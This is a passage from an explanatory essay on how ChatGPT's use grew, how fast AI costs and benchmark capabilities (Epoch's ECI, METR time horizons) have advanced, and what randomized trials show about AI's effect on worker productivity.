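People also began to use ChatGPT more heavily. On consumer plans, daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by sign-up date and found that messages per user had grown in every group. The earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023, even though OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, but their use began to grow again in late 2024 and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. The researchers credit both better models and users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities", but they can't determine from their data how much each contributed. By June 2026, people were still using it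 more often over time and for a wider range of tasks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

### What people use ChatGPT for

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They picked one message from each and had a language model classify it, so that no person read it. Three topics made up nearly 80% of use: practical guidance (such as tutoring or a workout plan), seeking information, and writing. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

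The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% between June 2024 and June 2025 because other uses grew faster. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, but the total grew more than fivefold, so the number of technical requests roughly doubled. Programmers were also moving to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT, which the sample doesn't cover.

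OpenAI's more recent data show a similar pattern, with somewhat different numbers. Work requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the consumer total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%, and coding help accounts for 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The 32.2% for work is higher than the 27% of June 2025, but this may not mean that work use recovered, because OpenAI seems to have changed how it samples or classifies messages. For July 2024, the newer data put writing at 34%, while the earlier study had 36%. The newer data also show a smaller rise in information-seeking (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Joining the two series into one trend is therefore risky.

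Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides a check from outside OpenAI. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by nearly 74,000 consenting people in the United States. Health was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because the Rutgers team sorted conversations by subject, while OpenAI sorts largely by the kind of help people want. A request to polish a letter to a doctor could count as health in the Rutgers study and as writing in OpenAI's. People who volunteer their chat logs may also differ from those who don't.

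None of these studies covers ChatGPT's first winter. The earliest messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified date from May 2024, a year and a half after the launch, so they are poor evidence of what first attracted users. The sample also excludes messages from the plans that OpenAI sells to companies and universities.

### The falling price

ChatGPT was free to use in December 2022, so falling prices can't have attracted its first users. They matter more for what came later, because a cheaper model costs less to give away and developers can use it for jobs that weren't worth the money before.

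Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI how fast the cost of a given level of performance is falling. On five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, they found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. The cost of reaching that score fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

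One of their examples is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. With a model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025, this cost about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, it cost 40 cents per thousand with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Studies that choose different levels and tests will therefore get different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found anything from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. The 13-fold figure is a good central estimate for recent years, but forecasters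 should not apply it to every task. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the detailed measurements start in 2023. Only rougher evidence covers the period before ChatGPT.

Prices can also fall without any improvement in the technology. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% within weeks of releasing it, while many customers were switching to cheaper models. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. Another commenter, Mira, pointed out that finished work also needs retries and a person to approve it. If our shop manager spends four minutes checking a refund figure, that time costs the same whether the model's work cost 30 cents or a fraction of a cent.

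### Did a capability overhang build up before ChatGPT?

A capability overhang is ability that a model has before people can use it. If an overhang explains the reaction to ChatGPT, the models of 2020 to 2022 should already have been able to do much of what impressed people, and fairly small changes should have been enough to make those abilities usable.

The InstructGPT experiment partly supports this. GPT-3 could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, but it needed careful prompting. Without it, GPT-3 answered one question about a short program correctly about half the time. The researchers also held a competition to find the best text to put before each request. With that text, GPT-3 won 29% of its comparisons with InstructGPT, up from 15% without it.

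Under the reward model's formula, a win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points and one of 71% to a lead of 0.90 points, so the added text closed about half the gap. This estimate is rough, since real preferences needn't follow the formula. But it suggests that about half of what the contractors liked in InstructGPT was already available from GPT-3 to someone willing to spend an hour looking for the right wording.

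The other half took training. It is unclear whether that training gave GPT-3 new ability or uncovered ability it already had. The small amount of compute used suggests that it uncovered existing ability, at least for knowledge, and so do Zhang and colleagues' results on base models. Their results on maths are harder to interpret, because a base model that fails a problem may lack the skill or may just not have produced a proper attempt.

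The idea of an overhang describes 2022 well but 2020 only in part. The models on sale in 2022 were close to the one behind ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 of 2020 was a weaker product. Even when GPT-3 was given good prompts, contractors mostly preferred InstructGPT's answers. The overhang was also easier to spot afterwards. In 2021 an outsider could see that GPT-3 improved with better prompts, but had little basis for guessing how much more OpenAI would get out of it with another year of training.

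The overhang continued after ChatGPT's release. If Chatterji and colleagues are right that people in 2025 were still finding new uses for abilities the models already had, use could have kept rising for some time even if the models had stopped improving.

### Why the causes can't be fully separated

OpenAI launched ChatGPT with one combination of base model, instruction training, interface and price, and offered it to everyone, so there was no control group to show what each change contributed. Two options for each of these four factors would give 16 combinations, such as the 2020 GPT-3 in a free chat window, or the new model in the same window for a monthly fee. To measure the contribution of each change, OpenAI would have had to release many versions at once. It could have given each combination to a random group of people and counted how many came back a month later.

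The closest available comparison for ChatGPT is the paid service OpenAI was already running in 2022. But that service's customers were mostly developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the product from the effect of reaching a different audience.

The causes probably also depended on one another. A free chat window would have been much less useful with a model that made false claims such as that pumpkins are magnets, and a helpful model did little for people who didn't know it existed. If the reaction needed both, it may not make sense to attribute, say, 40% of it to the interface and 60% to the model.

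Even the 16-way trial would have had a problem, because people heard about ChatGPT from one another. Someone assigned to raw GPT-3 would soon have seen a friend's results from the instruction-trained version and asked to switch.

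## What benchmark records show about the pace of progress

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's model, interface and price at about the same time, so user counts can't show how much the models had improved. Benchmark results can help if they go back far enough. If model capability jumped in 2022, models released that year should score well above the trend of earlier models.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures jumps in years of earlier progress. It extends the old trend to the date of the new result and sees how far above the trend the result lies:

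size in years = (new result − result the trend predicts) ÷ (earlier progress per year)

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump ahead of the trend a discontinuity. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an example from computer chess, where ratings in 2007 jumped ahead of the trend by slightly more than five years of progress. The method excludes the first instance of anything because the result is not very informative. For example, the first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate.

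To find out how common discontinuities are, AI Impacts (2015) collected records for 38 metrics, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and kept revising them until 2021. Twenty of the 38 had at least one discontinuity. Twelve had one worth more than a century of progress and clear enough to count as robust. Some events moved several metrics at once, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events of this size. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its trend.

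Twelve of 38 is nearly a third, but the group mostly investigated technologies that people had suggested because they looked discontinuous, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. A rougher outside estimate was that about four of 50 technologies would have a jump that large and clear. Neither of the two AI cases on the group's list had a discontinuity of more than ten years. One was chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and the other was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, though the group had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with.

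Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity can depend heavily on the shape of the trend it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, with the growth rate itself already rising. Judging whether a language model is a discontinuity involves the same choice of trend, usually with far fewer data points.

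### The dispute over GPT-3

Forecasters argued about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity. One plotted results on Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a model predicts text, and found that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. Some considered this a modest discontinuity, though it falls well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Others said GPT-3 had simply cost more. It had ten times as many parameters as the previous largest language model, which Microsoft had announced only four months earlier. But the largest models had grown about elevenfold in the year before that, so GPT-3 reached its size only about eight months earlier than that growth rate implied. On this view, GPT-3's loss was roughly what the scaling law predicted for its size, and a real discontinuity would require a sudden jump in spending.

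The compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Almost nothing can get ten years ahead of a trend that steep, and even an enormous jump in spending might not be enough. Suppose that the largest projects cost $100 million and a government secretly spent $1 trillion. That is 10,000 times as much, or a little over 13 doublings, which is less than four years of progress at that rate. A language model could therefore disrupt every company's plans without counting as a discontinuity by the ten-year standard.

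The best argument that GPT-3 was ahead of the trend was that loss might be the wrong thing to measure. Task scores can jump while loss falls smoothly, so GPT-3 could have been on trend at predicting text but far ahead of it at reasoning or writing code. Nobody had a long record of those abilities to check this against.

Even the transformer, the network design that language models have used since 2017, was equivalent to just under two years of progress in algorithms, according to a study summarized by CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory. The researchers found that growth in compute had sped up but found no sign that progress in algorithms had.

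### How the ECI links benchmarks

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show a long trend. Weak and terrible models both score about zero, and once models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish good models from excellent ones, which is called saturation. When Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it had to use different benchmarks for each generation.

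The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one number for its capability, like a chess rating, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores. An early version covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

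The curve that connects capability to scores is S-shaped. For a single question, the usual formula is

P(model passes) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the slope. Say that b is 130 and a is 0.1. A model at 110 passes 12% of the time, one at 130 passes half the time, one at 150 passes 88% of the time and one at 170 passes 98% of the time. The last two models are as far apart as the middle two, but their scores differ by only 10 percentage points instead of 38. A harder benchmark would separate them better, and the index gets its information about them from such benchmarks.

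Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Strictly speaking, a benchmark only ranks models, and a small gain in score could reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. If the S-curve is right, ECI points are equal in one limited sense, because each extra point multiplies a model's odds of passing a given question by the same factor. The points may still differ in how much usefulness they add, so a forecaster who says that progress doubled on the ECI is describing odds on test questions.

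Epoch also acknowledges that one number can't describe everything a model does, that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that scores depend on how the tester runs the model.

The biggest problem with using the series to study 2022 is that it starts too late. The current version starts in 2023, and an extended version that Epoch AI published starts with models from December 2021. In the extended version, the March 2022 version of GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, with an uncertainty range of 104 to 122, and GPT-4 scores 125.8 a year later. That gain of about 7 points in a year is close to the pace of the next two years, so there is no unusual jump around ChatGPT's launch.

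OpenAI's models may have jumped just before this. InstructGPT, from January 2022, scored 104.6 points, so they apparently gained 14 points in the next two months. The ranges of the two scores overlap, so the actual gain could be much smaller. InstructGPT was also a retrained version of the 2020 GPT-3, so some of the gain may reflect two years of pre-training improvements appearing in a single release. Any jump came eight months before ChatGPT.

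### How METR computes time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a benchmark record going back to 2019 that compares models with people by measuring how long a task takes a skilled person and whether a model can do it. In *Against the METR graph*, the AI newsletter Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal."

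Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, nearly all to do with software. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One in the middle, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. The longest take eight hours or more. METR had skilled people attempt most of the tasks, for more than 2,500 hours in all, and timed them. Then it gave the tasks to 13 models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

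P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

The 50 minutes refers to how long tasks take a person, although people often take it to mean how long the model works on its own. The model also fails some shorter tasks, which people often overlook. Horizons at an 80% success rate were about five times shorter, so on METR's tasks this model would fail about one in five jobs that take a person ten minutes. By the same curve, it would complete about one in five of those that take a person four hours.

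Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year.

The human completion times are the weakest part of METR's time-horizon measure. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A model's measured horizon therefore depends on whom METR compares it with.

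Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the horizons would still double at the same interval. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertain times, people who gave up, and tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

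METR's trend could still understate the pace of progress if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and so would the horizons of the newest models. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not mean equal increases in difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

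METR's tasks eventually became saturated too. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks that the model could still fail, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. By early 2026 the series could show that the best models were very good, but it was a poor measure of how good they were.

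### Were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ahead of the trend?

METR's record has only two models from before 2022, the minimum needed to estimate a trend. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and GPT-3's, 15 months later, was 9 seconds, which is a doubling about every seven months. The last column of the table extends that trend.

| Model | Date | Horizon in METR's original series | Horizon if the GPT-2 to GPT-3 trend had continued |
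|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | About 80 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | About 4.5 minutes |

GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, was below the trend line, and GPT-4 was almost exactly on it. Progress was slow for the two years before GPT-3.5 and fast in the year after, and the two periods roughly cancel out.

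A line through two points is unreliable. METR rounds to the nearest second, so GPT-2's true horizon could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which would put the prediction for GPT-4 anywhere from about 3 to 9 minutes. GPT-3.5 is below the line throughout that range. The horizons of a few seconds come from short one-step tasks, many of them multiple choice, which METR wrote because the early models couldn't do anything longer. These tasks don't measure how pleasant a model was to talk to or whether it understood a badly worded request, which is where instruction training helped most.

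Still, this is the best long record there is, and it doesn't support the idea that the models' abilities jumped suddenly in 2022. AI Impacts argues that being able to copy new software onto millions of machines rarely causes a discontinuity, because the software usually replaces something slightly worse that people already have. OpenAI's paying customers already had a slightly worse model in November 2022, but most people had never used a language model, so they saw several years of progress at once.

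The best models hardly improved on either measure in the year after GPT-4's release, even as companies and governments were rewriting their plans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* introduces a newer version of the series with more tasks, in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released a year later, both have horizons of about 4 minutes. On the ECI, Claude 3 Opus was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4.

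### The break in 2024

Progress sped up later. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 ECI points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

AI Impacts' method converts this into years. On the old trend, the best model of August 2025 would have had about 138 points. GPT-5 came out that month with 150, 12 points higher. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that is two years of progress. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was about 19 points, or three years, ahead of the old trend.

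No single model was responsible for the faster progress. The two biggest steps came from o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December, and each raised the best score by 6 or 7 points, about as much as a year of progress had before. The change was therefore mainly in the rate of progress, as has happened with other technologies. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, took the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by an average of 129 mph a year, up from 16.

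Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had changed speed, since noisy data can make it look as if it has when it hasn't. It compared eight curves on four measures of capability. One was a straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and one allowed a single bend. The other five got steadily steeper, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early results only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, added one more result, and repeated the process. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit past results well and still predict badly.

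Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of maths benchmarks. The two separate lines predicted these three best, showing a one-off jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves predicted them nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but a poor guide to how fast it will be next year.

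The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

It is less clear that reasoning training caused the whole acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch estimated the date of the break from the data and found that the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and that METR's series sped up by 40% in October. The average of 6 points a year also combines two very different years. The best non-reasoning models gained almost nothing between March 2023 and February 2024, then gained 11 points in the following year, close to the pace of reasoning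 models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points either way, so the flat year may be partly due to measurement error. But something besides long reasoning seems to have improved in 2024. Epoch says developers were making several changes over the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

Some of the acceleration in METR's series could come from its scale. The best horizons rose from 4 minutes to about 50 between early 2024 and early 2025, mostly within the range of task lengths where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder. The scale can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly after that.

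Another possible explanation is contamination, the leaking of test questions into training text. It gets worse as a benchmark ages and people discuss it online. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. Since METR's series accelerated too, contamination is unlikely to be the main cause of the acceleration.

The objection I would take most seriously is that these tests favour checkable tasks.

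Programs can mark code and maths automatically, so AI models are easy to test in these areas and easy to improve with reinforcement learning. Developers have concentrated on these areas. Three of Epoch's four measures rely mostly on programming and maths, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

METR had looked for this problem in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as quickly on both. All of the tasks had automatic scoring, though, so even the messy ones were tidier than most office work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter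 horizons than METR's chart shows.

### What METR found in November 2026

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says some of these abilities are still improving exponentially. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's previous update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Exponential growth in November doesn't rule out such a slowdown, because growth can stay exponential at a lower rate.

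The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers grade the designs. None was good enough to be useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. METR rated designs by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

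Those grades are hard to turn into a rate of progress. Nobody knows whether the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is larger than the gap between "borderline above" and excellent, and a few researchers' opinions are noisier than the results of a program that runs the code. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore have an estimated growth rate for tasks that a program can check, but know only the direction of change for the rest.

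Progress in pre-training seems to have sped up as well. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. After one year at the new rate, OpenAI would be about six years ahead of the old trend.

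This is one company's loss on one kind of text, and a model trained on more code of a similar style could lower this loss without improving much at anything else. The series also starts with GPT-3.5, so it can't show whether that model was a jump over earlier ones. But it suggests that pre-training at OpenAI improved at a fairly steady pace over the three years after ChatGPT, when public attention was changing most.

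### The acceleration at Anthropic

AI systems now do some of the research that produces the next ones, which could speed up progress further. METR spent several months studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

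As a rough check, Epoch's public scores show that Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It then rose 12.5 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5, a rate of 23 points a year. But no Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, and the rate measured to that date is 17 points a year. OpenAI was about 5 points ahead of Anthropic in December 2025, so some of Anthropic's gain may have been catching up. The best score from any company did not show the same speedup. It stayed close to Epoch's line of 14 points a year until June and was slightly below it by August.

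The public scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic made one large step with its Mythos class of models, which includes Fable, and otherwise progressed at the old pace. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend, and that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a step at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same underlying model, in which case they add less evidence than separate models would.

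Outsiders can't settle this with the published data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

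## Controlled trials of people working with AI

A benchmark tests a model on its own, on a task someone has already written out. A person using the model at work also has to decide what to ask for, wait for the answer, check it and fix it, so a model with a high score may save its user no time. Controlled trials measure that whole process by comparing how fast and how well people work with and without an AI tool.

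### Why researchers assign the tool at random

In 2020, a large American software company began giving its customer-support staff an AI assistant. Managers chose who got it, and they picked people who were already better at the job. Those people resolved 2.0 customer problems an hour before they had the assistant and 2.5 with it, while staff who never got it resolved 1.7. The 47% difference between 2.5 and 1.7 therefore overstates the assistant's effect.

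Comparisons can also mislead when workers choose for themselves whether to use AI. Volunteers may already be faster than their colleagues, or have work that suits the tool. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, such people are equally likely to land in either group, so a large difference afterwards probably comes from the tool. The groups can still differ by luck, especially when they are small, so researchers report a confidence interval. There is also no placebo, so workers know whether they have AI and may try harder or less hard because of it.

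Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the software company's rollout, in which there was no coin toss. They had records of 5,172 support workers, 1,636 of whom got the assistant, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Because people got it at different times, the researchers could compare changes instead of levels:

effect = (change in output after a worker gets the assistant) − (change over the same months among workers without it)

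After adjusting for experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with the assistant resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, a gain of 15% and about a third of the unadjusted figure. The method assumes that, without the assistant, both groups' productivity would have changed at the same pace. Another calculation, based on when each team first got access, gives a gain of 0.55 an hour, or about 28%. The company also ran a small randomized pilot with about 50 workers. It points to a similar effect, but the researchers didn't know who had been in the control group, so they had to use all the other workers without the assistant as the comparison.

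The assistant suggested replies, which the worker could ignore. It ran on GPT-3, with extra training on support chats in which top performers' chats counted for more. So a language model was making people measurably more productive about two years before ChatGPT. This required a specialized product, suitable training data and a three-hour course for each worker, and few people outside such companies would have noticed.

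### Writing and consulting

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, began testing it on 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each participant wrote two short pieces typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email, with bonuses for quality. Between the two pieces, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up.

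The control group took 27 minutes on the second piece. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%. Professionals who graded the work without knowing who had used AI scored the ChatGPT group's 18% higher. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and 10% to 20% of the control group used it anyway.

Participants added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third submitted its first answer unedited, and most of those who made changes spent two minutes or less editing. Longer editing didn't bring higher grades, and ChatGPT's raw output scored as well as the versions people handed in. The trial is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 could write a decent press release from a short brief, but weaker evidence about people and AI working together. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they didn't require precise facts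 or knowledge of a particular company. When Noy and Zhang later asked about real jobs, about a third of the people not using ChatGPT said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their work.

Two weeks after the experiment, the same follow-up surveys found that 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it in their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the shares were 42% and 27%. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, being introduced to ChatGPT probably caused most of the difference. Some people in early 2023 were going without a tool they would have found useful because they had never tried it.

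Later in 2023, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al.) tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. A third had no AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short course on prompting. About half of the consultants worked on an 18-step task to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Without AI, their answers averaged 4.4 out of 10. GPT-4 raised this to 5.7, or 5.9 with the course. Consultants with AI also finished more of the steps and reached the last one about 25% sooner.

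The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in a set of interview notes. The researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would go wrong on it without a good deal of human guidance. Of the consultants without AI, 84% chose the right brand, against 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the course. (The gap between the two AI groups could still be chance.)

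The consultants with AI were faster at this task too, by 18% to 30%. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated their recommendations as more coherent and persuasive than the control group's, even when the consultants had picked the wrong brand, so a chief executive would have had more trouble spotting the bad ones. But the researchers designed this single task to make one model fail, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary consulting.

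### METR's trial with experienced developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

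The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts forecast even larger cuts, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine learning specialists.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the developers knew but the AI lacked. The slowdown was worse on the tasks the developers knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, but 246 tasks are too few to say how much each one mattered.

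Other trials with developers had found gains. In one, programmers with AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster, but this is a small, standard exercise, and similar code was probably common in the model's training text. Cui and colleagues (2025) found 26% more output in field experiments, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Field experiments often measure output by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and someone with AI may split the same work into more of them. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether AI could be used. Its result may hold for experts on huge, familiar projects even if other developers gain a lot.

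### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The estimated cut for the new developers was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

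Some developers refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but 2 hours with AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 27% overall. If the developer holds back those four, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

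METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant to take part. Agents made working time harder to measure, because developers could leave one running and work on something else. A developer who finished two one-hour jobs in the same hour might record an hour for each, and the trial would then show no gain even though output had doubled.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's worry about the tasks that developers held back, though the data can't show how large the gain on those tasks would have been.

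METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially and that its raw figures are probably too low. Both conclusions seem likely, but they rest more on interviews and the pattern of refusals than on the measured times. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or giving everyone the same fixed task. Fixed tasks would stop people from withholding work, but would lose the realism that made the first trial valuable.

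### Trials of agents

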